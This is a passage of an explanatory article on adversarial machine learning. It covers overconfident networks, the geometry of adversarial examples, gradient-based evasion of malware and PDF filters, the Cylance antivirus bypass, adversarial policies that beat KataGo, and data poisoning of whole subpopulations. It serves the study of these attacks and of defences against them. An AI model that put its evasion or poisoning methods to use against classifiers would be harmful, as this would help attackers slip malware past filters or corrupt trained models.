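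The proof relies on a ReLU network being piecewise linear, meaning that it divides the input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions and each class score is a linear function of the input within each region. A straight path outwards from the origin therefore eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there on, each score changes at a constant rate, and the lead of the class with the fastest-rising score keeps growing. With two classes, a lead of 3 gives a confidence of 95% and a lead of 7 gives 99.9%. The only condition is that no two classes have scores that depend on the input in exactly the same way throughout a region, and such a match would be very unusual in a trained network.

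Other models, such as radial basis function networks, become less confident far from their training examples. Each score in such a network is a weighted sum of terms that shrink with distance from the examples. Far away, all the scores approach zero, so the classes become equally likely. The toy malware filter from the first section could work like this if it used its two vote totals as scores and converted them to percentages as a neural network does. Its confidence would be 98% at 1.3, 73% at 5.0 and 50.01% at 9, where the original version was over 99.99% confident.

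The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit, but pixel values stay between 0 and 1. Hein and colleagues therefore tested whether the same method works on images. They scaled up random noise until the network was 99.9% confident, which took a median factor of 1.5 for an MNIST network and 8.1 for a CIFAR-10 network. When they moved the results back into the valid range, the networks were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of them.

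They also tried training networks to be unsure about noise. One version learned from random noise images, and another from noise images first altered by up to 0.3 per pixel to make the network as confident as possible. The table gives the average confidence of three CIFAR-10 networks, which can't be lower than 10%.

| Input | Ordinary training | Noise added | Altered noise added |
|---|---|---|---|
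| CIFAR-10 test photographs | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| Photographs of house numbers | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| Random noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
| Adversarial examples | 100% | 100% | 63.3% |

Adding plain noise corrected the network's confidence on plain noise, but a search nearby still found images that the network was almost certain about. Adding altered noise worked much better and did not increase the test error. The theorem still applies to the new network, so altered noise can't remove the problem entirely and only raised the scaling factor needed for 99.9% confidence from 8.1 to 45.3.

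*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) reports that as inputs move away from the training data, a network's predictions often drift towards a constant, close to the best guess it could make without seeing the input. For a classifier with equally common classes, that means low confidence. The second row of the table fits this tendency, since the ordinary network is less confident about house numbers than about the photographs it was trained to recognise. The tendency is compatible with the earlier, seemingly opposite result, which describes what happens in the limit along a single direction. An attacker can still choose inputs that are exceptions to the tendency.

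### How large are the confident regions?

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) studied the "perceptual manifold" of a class, which is the set of all possible images that a network assigns to that class with over 90% confidence. For a standard network, nearly all the images they sampled from this set look like noise to a person.

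The procedure for sampling the set starts from an image of random noise. It repeatedly adjusts the pixels in the direction that most quickly raises the network's probability for the chosen class, and resets any value that leaves the range from 0 to 1. It stops when the network's confidence in that class passes 90%, then starts again from new noise to collect more samples.

One of their two measures of the samples' dimension is the participation ratio, (Σλ)²/Σλ², where the λ are the variances of the samples along their principal directions. These are perpendicular directions chosen to capture as much of the variation as possible. If the variance is equal in ten directions and zero in all others, the ratio is 10. If only two directions have any variance, 9 in one and 1 in the other, the ratio is about 1.2, because 90% of the variance is in one direction.

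The other measure compares each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In a space of d dimensions, the probability that the second neighbour is more than 10% further away than the first is 1.1^(−d). That is 15% for 20 dimensions and practically zero for 500, so d can be estimated from the observed distances. The number of samples needed for an accurate estimate grows exponentially with d, and with fewer samples the estimate is too low. Salvatore and colleagues therefore treat their large estimates as lower bounds.

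A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. The standard network in the table had 94.8% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy.

| Images of one class | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Natural photographs | about 10 | about 20 |
| Confident set, standard network | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Confident set, most robust networks | about 250 | at least 150 |

Larger images give similar results. On ImageNet, a standard network's confident sets have a participation ratio of over 130,000, out of 150,528 input dimensions, compared with about 20 for natural images. CLIP, which scores how well an image matches a text, has no fixed classes, so Salvatore and colleagues sampled images that scored at least 0.6 for a given text. An ordinary photograph scores about half that for a vague description. The participation ratio was over 135,000 both for "a photo of a bedroom"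 and for a string of random letters.

Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had lower-dimensional confident sets. In a network with 43% robust accuracy, the participation ratio, a measure of dimension, ranged from 1,397 to 3,016 depending on the class, and the samples were still unrecognisable. In a network with 71%, a few classes had much lower ratios, and people could recognise some of the samples, including horses (ratio 140), dogs (133) and deer (80).

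Salvatore and colleagues argue that high dimension causes vulnerability, because a set that extends in nearly every direction lies close to every image. They illustrate this with an ellipsoid of d dimensions placed at random in the 3,072-dimensional cube of possible images. Each direction in which the ellipsoid has no extent adds 1/6 on average to the squared distance from a random point. In the other directions, only the gap beyond the ellipsoid's edge adds to the distance. The expected squared distance falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for one with all 3,072 dimensions. In the networks, the squared distance from random noise to the confident set was about 600 for the lowest-dimensional sets and approached zero for the highest. Distances from natural images were slightly shorter and closely tracked those from noise.

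The ellipsoid explains the direction of the trend better than how large the trend is. The attacks in the robustness tests may change each value by at most 8/255, which allows a squared distance of about 3, far less than 50. Real confident sets also have more complicated shapes than an ellipsoid, and distance depends on shape as well as dimension.

The sampling method may produce part of the correlation. The initial noise varies equally in all 3,072 directions, so if a network needs only a tiny adjustment to become confident, the finished samples are still almost pure noise and will have a high participation ratio. A short distance and a high ratio then partly reflect the same thing. Strictly speaking, the confident set has all 3,072 dimensions even for a robust network. Confidence changes continuously, so any point where it exceeds 90% is surrounded by a small ball of points where it also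 does. The participation ratio describes how the samples spread out within that set.

None of the 18 networks had been trained specifically to lower the dimension, so we can't tell from the comparison whether lowering it would make a network robust. Adversarial training could be reducing both the dimension and the vulnerability. A small change to an input, even one that is meaningless noise, can make a standard network nearly certain of any chosen class, and this is the result that depends least on these arguments.

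### Errors on and off the data manifold

If adversarial examples lie off the data manifold, more natural data should do little to remove them. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, tested this on a data set whose manifold they knew exactly. A program generated the images by randomly shifting, shearing, scaling and rotating the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts. For any altered image, they could search for the closest image the program could produce from the same letter and font.

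For ordinary adversarial examples, the closest image on the manifold was almost always the original, so the attack had moved almost directly away from the manifold. The same pattern appeared with handwritten characters, where the manifold was approximated using each image's 50 nearest neighbours. *GeoDetect* (2026) found that attacks on CLIP shift its learned features towards directions rarely seen with clean images.

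A right angle between attacks and the manifold shows that attacks don't follow the manifold, but not that networks are unusually fragile off it. Although the letter images have 784 pixels, they vary in only a few ways apart from the choice of letter and font, so a random direction would also be almost perpendicular to the manifold.

Stutz and colleagues also searched for adversarial examples on the manifold by altering the program's settings instead of the pixels. For real images, they used a generative model that had learned a set of adjustable settings for each class. They found such examples, but these were much harder to find and involved meaningful changes, such as removing the tail of a handwritten 8 or the collar of a pullover.

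Stutz and colleagues then varied the number of training images from 250 to 40,000. With more data, both the test error and the success rate of attacks that stayed on the manifold fell. The success rate of ordinary attacks hardly changed unless the network had adversarial training. They conclude that errors on the manifold are ordinary generalisation errors that an attacker finds by searching. This is most convincing for the letters, because they could only approximate the manifold for real images. On photographs of faces, most of the supposedly on-manifold examples were not very realistic.

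Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, found errors on the manifold even in an extremely accurate network. The network was trained on 50 million random points to tell whether a point in 500 dimensions lay on a sphere of radius 1 or one of radius 1.3, and it made no errors on 20 million new points. The researchers then searched for errors while keeping each point on its own sphere. The errors they found averaged only 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere, while the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart.

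They proved that this is unavoidable for any classifier with a small but nonzero error rate on these spheres. In n dimensions, the average distance from a random point on the inner sphere to the nearest error is at most about Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n, where μ is the error rate there and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function used for randomised smoothing. With n = 500, this average is at most about 0.10 for an error rate of 1%, and only 0.23 for an error rate of one in ten million. Most of the surface of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to any given equator, so even an error region gathered around one pole must reach close to the equator to cover 1% of the surface.

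Gilmer and colleagues disagree with Stutz and colleagues less than it first appears, since both treat errors on the manifold as generalisation errors. But the letters Stutz and colleagues used vary in only a handful of ways, while each of the spheres Gilmer and colleagues used has 499 dimensions. Even with 50 million training points, half of them on the inner sphere, a new point on that sphere is about 1.2 away from the nearest training point, compared with 1.41 for two random points. A point can therefore lie on the manifold and still be in a sparse region. Gilmer and colleagues found no errors when they repeated the experiment in fewer than 100 dimensions. Even in 500 dimensions, a simpler network whose form suited the task learned a perfect boundary from 50 million points, but not from one million.

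The spheres are a poor guide to how close errors must be to real images. An ordinary MNIST network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of 1.3 from the digits. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a set that contained 1% of the digits and was 6.59 away on average, so the network's error rate alone does not require errors to be as close as 1.3.

### Why random noise rarely finds these errors

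Developers seldom find nearby errors by adding random noise to test images, because in a space with many dimensions a random direction is almost perpendicular to the direction that leads to the decision boundary. In n dimensions, a random step of length L typically moves an input only about L/√n towards a given flat boundary. For a CIFAR-10 image, √n is about 55. If the smallest successful attack has length 1, random noise must have a length of around 55 to cross the boundary.

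Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved in *Robustness of classifiers* that this square-root rule also holds for curved boundaries if they do not curve too much. They also found that real networks closely followed the rule.

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, calculated how rarely random noise changes a classifier's decision. If an input is at distance ε from a flat decision boundary and the noise is a random point in an n-dimensional ball of radius δ, the chance of crossing the boundary is at most ½(1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2). With 3,072 dimensions and noise up to five times the size of the smallest attack, the chance is less than 1 in 10²⁷.

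They also trained networks to distinguish pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, and an attack succeeded on about 90% of test images. They then tried 2,000 random changes on each vulnerable image. When the changes were up to twice the size of the successful attack, at least one of the 2,000 worked on only 0.17% of the images. This rose to 2.6% at up to five times the size and 41% at ten times. These rates are low, but far higher than the formula for a flat boundary would allow. Either the boundaries curve around the images or the attacks did not find the shortest route to the boundary. The second explanation is likely, because the attacks searched along only one direction per image.

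A classifier that rarely misclassifies noisy copies of an input can still make an error very close to the original. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) uses the same geometry as randomised smoothing to estimate the distance to the nearest error. If a linear classifier gets 1% of noisy copies wrong when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 per value, the nearest error is 0.23 away from the original. In 3,072 dimensions, the noisy copies are about 5.5 away, 24 times as far. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet came close to this prediction.

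Ford and colleagues also plotted flat slices through the input space, each containing an image, an error found by random noise and an error found by an attack. In these slices, both errors lay in a single large region with a nearly straight edge, rather than in the scattered pockets that Szegedy and colleagues imagined. An error region can be large and come very close to an image, yet random noise will rarely move the image into it.

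Evidence is mixed on whether training with noise moves that edge away. Ford and colleagues found that this training increased the average distance to the nearest error, though adversarial training increased that distance more. Sutton and colleagues found that even large amounts of noise did little to reduce the share of images open to attack, and that such noise greatly reduced accuracy.

An attacker with only partial control over the direction of a change can still do much better than random noise. Fawzi and colleagues showed that an attacker who searches within m randomly chosen dimensions out of n needs a change about √(n/m) times the smallest possible one. For a CIFAR-10 image, searching 1% of the dimensions therefore requires a change about 10 times the minimum, compared with 55 times for random noise.

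## How do attackers find and use sparse regions?

Suppose one natural case in a million falls in a region where a malware filter is always wrong. The region adds 0.0001 percentage points to the filter's error rate. A test set of 10,000 natural cases has a 1% chance of including any case from the region, and a developer would need about three million cases to raise that chance to 95%. An attacker who finds the region can make every file fall within it, and the filter will misclassify them all.

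### Average error and worst-case error

Developers measure a classifier's average error over natural cases, but an attacker cares about the worst case, the highest error among all the inputs he can produce. A low average puts almost no limit on the worst case. Training doesn't correct this, because it also reduces average error, and one example in a million hardly changes what a classifier learns.

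Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, point out that attackers deliberately break the assumption that new cases come from the same distribution as the training data. In 2006, for example, spammers began to put their messages into attached images, which text-only filters could not read. Defenders responded with software that extracts text from images, and spammers then added visual noise to make the text hard to extract. Designers could not have foreseen this change from a text filter's accuracy on older mail. Biggio and colleagues recommend simulating attacks before releasing a classifier, though they admit that predicting how attackers will change the data is difficult, if not impossible.

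The attacker can reach only part of the input space, because his file must still function after he alters it.

### Following the score downhill

The same group had already published a general method for finding errors within those limits. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, consider classifiers that compute a score g(x) for each input x and label it benign if the score is below zero. The attacker starts from a malicious file x₀ and looks for the lowest score within a distance d_max of it:

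minimise g(x), subject to d(x, x₀) ≤ d_max

The file passes with any score below zero, but if it only just passes, the designer could catch it by lowering the threshold slightly. The attacker therefore aims for the lowest score he can reach.

The search uses gradient descent. At each step, the attacker's program calculates which small change to the features lowers the score fastest and makes that change. If the new point is further than d_max from the original file, the program moves it back to the edge of the permitted range. The program stops when further steps no longer lower the score. An attacker who can't see inside the classifier collects similar files of his own, has the classifier label them, and trains a substitute on those labels. He then runs the search on the substitute's score, written ĝ(x).

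This search often leads into sparse regions. The score estimates how likely a file is to be malicious given its features, regardless of how common such files are, so nothing keeps the search close to real data.

Biggio and colleagues point out that sparse regions are unreliable for the attacker as well. The score there may be flat, so no small change lowers it and the search stalls while the verdict is still "malicious". The substitute may also classify a file differently from the real classifier, because neither had enough examples there to determine the answer. In the toy malware filter, for example, the nearest-neighbour verdict at 9 changed with the number of neighbours, so an attacker who tested his file on one version could fail against another.

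Their solution is to add a term for training density:

minimise ĝ(x) − (λ/n) Σ k((x − xᵢ)/h)

The sum runs over n benign examples xᵢ that the attacker has collected. The function k gives each one a weight that falls with its distance from x, as in the distance-weighted vote, and h is the bandwidth. The sum is therefore large where benign examples are dense, and λ sets how much this density counts relative to the score. With λ = 0, the attacker follows the score alone. A larger λ steers the search towards regions full of benign examples, where the substitute and the real classifier probably agree. This route is less direct, so the attacker usually has to make more changes.

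Biggio and colleagues illustrate the difference with a simple classifier that separates handwritten 3s from 7s. Without the density term, the search turned a 3 into an image that the classifier labelled 7 but that barely resembled a 7. With the term, the result looked like a mixture of the two digits.

### Evading a PDF filter

They then tested the method on malware hidden in PDF files. They used 500 malicious and 500 benign files, half for training and half for testing, and represented each file by how often each of about 100 structural keywords occurred in it. Removing objects from a PDF tends to corrupt it, but adding them is easy, so the simulated attacker could only increase the counts. They set each classifier's threshold so that it wrongly blocked 0.5% of benign files.

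The weakest classifier was a linear support vector machine, which multiplies each keyword count by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Adding five to ten keywords evaded it almost every time. Because the weights are the same for every file, the best attack is to add the keyword that lowers the score most until its count reaches the maximum, then move on to the next one. A support vector machine with a curved boundary took somewhat more added keywords to evade.

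Neural networks at first seemed much more robust. But their scores were almost flat far from the decision boundary, so for many malicious files the search could not even begin. With the density term the attacker had a direction to follow, and evasion became far more successful. The networks' apparent robustness was a failure of the first attack. (Against the linear classifier, where the first attack already worked, the density term made evasion less successful for the same number of changes.)

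Keeping the classifier secret gave little protection. Without the density term, an attacker with a substitute classifier trained on 100 files did almost as well as one who knew the real classifier completely. The study is small and its classifiers are simple by current standards, so the exact figures matter less than how quickly the attacks succeeded.

An attack that uses the density term ends in a region that is sparse only in malicious examples. Benign examples are plentiful there, and nearly every natural file with those keyword counts is benign. Malicious examples are missing because malware authors had no reason to produce such files before the filter existed. More natural data from before the attack would therefore make the classifier more confident that the attack files are benign. To catch these files, a designer needs examples of the attack itself, or features that record whether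 a file contains a working exploit.

### Which class do unfamiliar inputs get?

A classifier still gives a verdict on a file that resembles nothing in its training set, and which verdict it gives matters a great deal to the attacker. Two variants of the toy filter, which has malicious training files at 1.0 to 1.6 and a benign one at 5.0, show why.

The first variant labels a file malicious if the malicious votes have a total weight of at least 0.5, and benign otherwise. It flags everything between −0.78 and 3.38, so a malware author with a file at 1.3 can evade it by moving the file any distance of 2.08 or more in either direction. The second variant labels a file benign only if the benign vote has a weight of at least 0.5. It lets through only files between 3.82 and 6.18, so the malware author has to move the file to within 1.18 of the known benign file. If he moves it as far as 9, the filter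 blocks it.

The first variant draws a closed boundary around the malicious examples and labels everything outside it benign. The second draws one around the benign examples and labels everything outside it malicious. This difference matters more with many features than with one, because nearly all of the input space is then empty and gets the default label. Biggio and colleagues conclude that a tight boundary around the benign class forces attackers to imitate benign files, which some cannot do because their files must contain an exploit. They suggest penalising "blind spots", sparse regions that the classifier labels benign, during training.

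Security software had used both kinds of boundary long before this. A signature scanner compares files with known malicious patterns and allows anything that does not match, so a small change to the code can be enough to evade it. An anomaly detector for network traffic learns what normal traffic looks like and raises an alarm at anything else. Biggio and colleagues note in their 2014 chapter that such detectors often have high false-alarm rates, because harmless traffic can be unusual too. The second toy filter likewise blocks a harmless program at 9 along with the malware.

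A tight boundary around the benign class therefore misses fewer attacks but more often misclassifies rare, legitimate cases, such as programs in an obscure language. It also doesn't stop an attacker who can imitate benign files in every feature the classifier measures, which is roughly what the PDF attack with the density term does.

### The Cylance bypass

In July 2019 the Australian security firm Skylight Cyber published a bypass of CylancePROTECT, a commercial antivirus product that used a neural network to classify programs. The researchers appended strings of text from one video game to known malware. SecurityWeek's *BlackBerry Cylance Downplays, Patches Antivirus Bypass* reports that the product then classified over 83% of 384 malicious files as benign, and that it appeared to give special treatment to files associated with the game.

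The CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) reports a success rate of about 85% for the researchers and 50% in the company's internal tests. The company disputed that the bypass was universal, describing it as a way around one of the product's anti-malware components in certain circumstances. Even at 50%, an attacker needs only a couple of attempts on average and does not have to rewrite the malware.

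Sparse data probably explains part of this. Before the bypass, malware authors had no reason to include text from this game, so the training set presumably held few or no malicious files containing it. If so, training would not have corrected a rule that such text means a file is safe, and ordinary testing would not have exposed the rule.

But a lack of such examples doesn't explain why the text outweighed everything else. The malicious code was still in the file, unchanged, and the product had detected it just before. A classifier that gave the rest of the file enough weight would still have flagged the file, even though the combination was new. The CERT Coordination Center, which tracks software vulnerabilities, attributes the bypass to "over-reliance on specific details" and considers this a common weakness of machine learning. Over-reliance seems to be the main fault, and sparse data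 the reason nobody noticed it. The linear PDF classifier had a similar fault, since a few keywords could outweigh all the others.

Cylance's repair also mostly addressed the model's reliance on particular features. The company added checks for tampering, changed the model to detect when certain features carried disproportionate weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. It had a patch ready three days after the disclosure. The CERT Coordination Center expected the patch to stop the published strings but thought attackers would almost certainly still be able to fool the model by manipulating the remaining features. It inferred this from similar networks that researchers had fooled in tasks such as face recognition. CERT acknowledged that there was no public evidence on whether the structure of program files makes such attacks harder.

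### Beating superhuman Go programs

The game of Go is a cleaner test, because the attacker has no special powers and the victim is far better than any human. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually of 19 by 19 lines. Connected stones of one colour form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and a group with none left is captured.

KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program, learns by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves for a board position and estimates the probability of winning, much as a classifier estimates the probability of a class. A search then looks ahead and uses the network to evaluate the positions it reaches. The amount of search is measured in visits per move, roughly the number of positions examined.

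Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program, the adversary, to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could submit positions to KataGo's network and see its suggested moves, but had no access to its weights. It began by playing weaker versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as its win rate rose.

The first adversary learned to trick KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo used no search. Wang, Gleave and colleagues then gave KataGo a hand-written rule against premature passing, and this adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

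The researchers then trained a new adversary against the repaired version of KataGo, and it learned a different attack. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a smaller group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. With 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players, but the adversary beat it in 97.3% of 1,000 games. At 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

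The adversary plays Go badly enough to lose to human amateurs, but it beats KataGo by reaching positions that KataGo misjudges. For most of a game it goes on to lose, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, and it often detects the danger only one move before the capture. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the strategy from the game records and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot a head start of nine stones, an advantage that would make a human professional practically certain to beat anyone.

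### Why rings of stones?

David Wu, who created KataGo, gave a likely explanation in a 2023 online discussion. KataGo's network was convolutional, so in each layer information passes only between neighbouring points on the board. Wu suggests that the network learned to count a group's liberties by passing running totals from stone to stone. This gives the right answer if the group branches like a tree. If the group forms a large ring, the totals can keep circulating, so the network counts the same liberties several times and the group appears safer than it is.

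Wu estimates that large rings of this kind matter in fewer than 0.1% of natural games, so the simple counting rule almost always works. A correct rule would be harder to learn and use more of the network's capacity, but would barely reduce the average error. When he edited a position to break the ring but kept the surrounded group inside it, the misjudgement consistently disappeared, which supports his explanation. He was over 70% confident in the general explanation.

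If he is right, the weakness comes from generalising a rule that is nearly always correct to a region where it fails. KataGo has played tens of millions of training games, so even a very rare type of position may have occurred thousands of times. But such positions were too small a share of the games to make a better rule worthwhile.

### Three defences

KataGo's developers began training against the attack in December 2022. They started 0.08% of the self-play games from positions with rings, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but it began winning again after Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained it further against a newer, defended network.

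In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence on later networks and tried two others. First, they repeated adversarial training for nine rounds, each time training KataGo against the latest adversary and then training the adversary against the improved KataGo. Second, they replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, in which distant points on the board can exchange information directly. The table gives results from both papers.

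| Version of the victim | Attack | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 KataGo, no defence | Ring | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| May 2023 KataGo, trained on rings | Ring, retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 KataGo, more such training | Ring, retrained | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 KataGo | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024 KataGo | Ring, retrained | 65,536 | 56% |
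| After nine rounds | Last adversary of the nine | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | New adversary | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | Same new adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring, retrained | 65,536 | 78% |

The "gift" attack relies on a rule against repeating earlier positions, not on rings. KataGo gives up two stones and would need to take one back, but the rule forbids the recapture. The network's input marks the moves that this rule forbids, but the rule very rarely affects the best move, so the network has probably learned to ignore it in such positions.

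Some of these figures are encouraging for defenders. The new adversary did well against the nine-round version at 512 visits but almost never won at 4,096 visits, where the undefended network had lost nearly every game. Search also generally lowers the adversary's win rate. Training against a known attack takes little computing power. In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them.

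Each repair protects against little beyond the attack it was built for. After nine rounds, KataGo could beat all the earlier adversaries, but the last one still often won by using a slightly different ring. A new adversary needed less than 5% of the victim's training compute to reach an 81% win rate. Human players find the variants only subtly different and about equally easy to handle. Tseng and colleagues infer that what the network learned does not carry over smoothly from one variant to the next.

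This complicates the sparse-data explanation. If a lack of rings were the whole problem, training on many games with rings should have mostly solved it. Wu had already noted that ring positions come in many tactical types, some harder to learn than others, so each type may still be rare even after the general pattern has become common. The results fit that account, but they would also fit if the right rule were hard for the network to learn from any number of examples.

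The vision transformer shows that convolution alone does not explain the vulnerability. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because an opponent with the same habits seldom creates the positions that would expose them. The network's design may still matter. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, alternated convolutional and transformer layers and reduced the attack's success from 70% to 24% on positions from 24 recorded games. But they did not train a new adversary against their network, and the defended versions of KataGo had also looked safe until someone trained new adversaries against them.

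### The position in 2026

The KataGo project reports over 95 million training games and added strong new networks in March and April 2026. In August it released networks based on transformers, according to *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, a post by the Go analysis service AI Sensei. The published tests with newly trained adversaries appear to stop at the May 2024 network, so it is unclear how well the current networks would resist such attacks. For AI systems more broadly, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes adversarial training as "a standard but flawed defense".

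In ordinary play, the gap between KataGo and humans is still wide. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, played three games against it with a two-stone head start. He had asked for the handicap because, he said, "humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game" (Son, 2026, *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*). He lost the first game and won the next two, a result that The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) called historic. Shin said afterwards he still could not be confident of beating KataGo consistently with two stones. By contrast, the researcher who used the ring attack had beaten an earlier version of KataGo while giving it a nine-stone head start.

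## How can a few planted training examples take over a sparse region?

An attacker who can add training examples can create a region where the classifier is wrong instead of searching for one that already exists. How many examples he needs depends on how many genuine ones lie nearby. The toy malware filter has four malicious training files between 1.0 and 1.6 and a benign one at 5.0. The table shows how planted files change the filter's verdict at the point where they are added.

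| Planted files | Malicious weight there | Benign weight there | Verdict there |
|---|---|---|---|
| One labelled benign, at 1.3 | 3.902 | 1.001 | malicious, 80% |
| Four labelled benign, at 1.3 | 3.902 | 4.001 | benign, 51% |
| One labelled malicious, at 9 | 1.000 | 0.0003 | malicious, 99.97% |
| One labelled benign, at −3 | 0.0006 | 1.000 | benign, 99.94% |

Inside the cluster, one false label gets only 20% of the vote, and the attacker needs four to change the verdict. At 9, the original "benign" verdict rested on a weight of only 0.0003, so a single planted file reverses it, along with the verdict on every file above 7. This would help someone who wants the filter to block a rival's harmless program. A malware author would instead plant a false benign file at −3 and then give his malware the same feature value. If the cluster held a thousand times as many malicious files, an attacker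 would need about 3,900 planted files to change the verdict at 1.3, but still only one at 9.

Ordinary testing would miss a file planted at 9 or −3, because neither changes the verdict on any of the five original files. The pruning method that Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri designed to defend against evasion would also miss it, because it keeps a lone example if no example with the opposite label is nearby.

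### Poisoning a whole subpopulation

Real attackers rarely know which inputs the classifier will later receive. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) therefore studies attacks on a whole subpopulation. The attacker wants the classifier to misclassify new, unaltered members of the group while its accuracy elsewhere stays the same. He can add training examples but can't see or remove the existing ones. He also has separate, similar data on which he can train a network like the victim's.

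Researchers tested two ways of choosing the group to attack. In the first, the attacker uses existing annotations, such as race and age band. In the second, the attacker passes his own data through his network and sorts the examples into 100 clusters by their learned features. Clustering by learned features made the attack more damaging than clustering by raw pixels. On a small network for CIFAR-10 photographs, accuracy in the five worst-hit clusters fell by 33 percentage points with learned features, compared with 19 with pixels.

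In the simplest attack, the attacker then takes examples of the chosen group from their own data, gives them all the same wrong label and adds them to the training set. The table shows how much accuracy large networks lost on new members of the five worst-hit clusters, at different ratios of planted examples to genuine group members.

| Task and number of training examples | Half as many planted | Equal number planted | Twice as many planted |
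|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs, 25,000 | 29 points | 62 points | 63 points |
| Gender from photographs of faces, 7,000 | 24 points | 39 points | 43 points |
| Sentiment of film reviews, 12,500 | 4 points | 13 points | 30 points |

In the worst case, 126 planted images, or 0.5% of the CIFAR-10 training set, lowered accuracy on one group by about 74 points. With equal numbers of planted and genuine examples, average accuracy outside the target group fell by 1.3 points on CIFAR-10, 2.9 on faces and 0.5 on reviews, so a developer who looked only at overall accuracy might not notice the attack.

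These results are for the worst-hit groups, which Jagielski and colleagues identified after the attacks, so an attacker who picks a group in advance should expect a smaller loss. Knowing the victim's type of network also helps the attacker. When the researchers formed the CIFAR-10 clusters with a different type of network, the loss in the five worst-hit groups fell from 62 points to 16.

### Why some of these attacks have no algorithmic defence

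Jagielski and colleagues prove that one kind of classifier can't resist the attack. Suppose the data consist of k separate subpopulations, and the classifier gives each one the majority label among its own training examples. The attacker finds the subpopulation with the fewest training examples and plants a copy of each one with the opposite label, so the group now contains equal numbers of both labels. The training set would be the same if the original labels were false and the planted ones genuine, so no algorithm can tell from the data which half to discard.

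The smallest of k groups contains at most n/k of the n training examples, so the attack needs at most n/k planted examples, and often far fewer. With 1,000 training examples and five groups, the general limit is 200, but if the rarest group makes up 1% of the data, 20 planted examples are enough with over 99% probability.

The proof assumes that decisions are completely local. That is roughly true of nearest-neighbour rules, but real networks also use examples from other groups. In the experiments, no group's accuracy fell to zero, even with two planted examples for every genuine one. The theorem also covers only automatic defences. A person who checked a sample from the group could tell which labels were right, but would first have to know which group to check.

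Automatic defences had mixed results. TRIM repeatedly discards the training examples that the current model fits worst. It eliminated a 48-point loss of accuracy in one group of faces, but in another the loss rose from 24 points to 26. Once the model has learned the planted labels for a group, it fits the genuine examples badly, so TRIM discards them and reinforces the attack. Activation clustering, another defence, found every planted face but also discarded a quarter of the training set, and accuracy in the target group barely recovered.

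### Does rarity explain which groups are vulnerable?

In *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, Rose, Suya and Evans (2023) attacked linear classifiers, whose boundary is a single straight line or its equivalent in more dimensions. They counted the planted examples needed to make the classifier get half of a group wrong, for about 12,000 groups in artificial data and 2,700 in census data. A group's size was a poor predictor of this number. If each group's label depended only on its own examples, small groups would always need the fewest planted examples.

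A much better predictor was how much worse a classifier would have to fit the clean training data to get the group wrong. Rose and colleagues took the best classifier they found that misclassified at least half of the group and compared its training loss, a measure of how poorly a model fits its data, with that of the normal classifier. If the difference is small, the boundary can move past the group without changing much else, but if it is large, the attacker also has to outweigh the surrounding clean examples.

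Similar groups can therefore take very different numbers of planted examples to attack. The census task was to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Among women in clerical jobs, changing the prediction for those recorded as "unmarried" took about 300 planted examples, equal to 2% of the training set. For those recorded as "not in family", it took about 1,100, or 7%. The two groups were similar in size, and the clean classifier got every member of both right. A group was often easier to attack if many people with the same characteristics actually had the label the attacker wanted, although this didn't explain all the variation.

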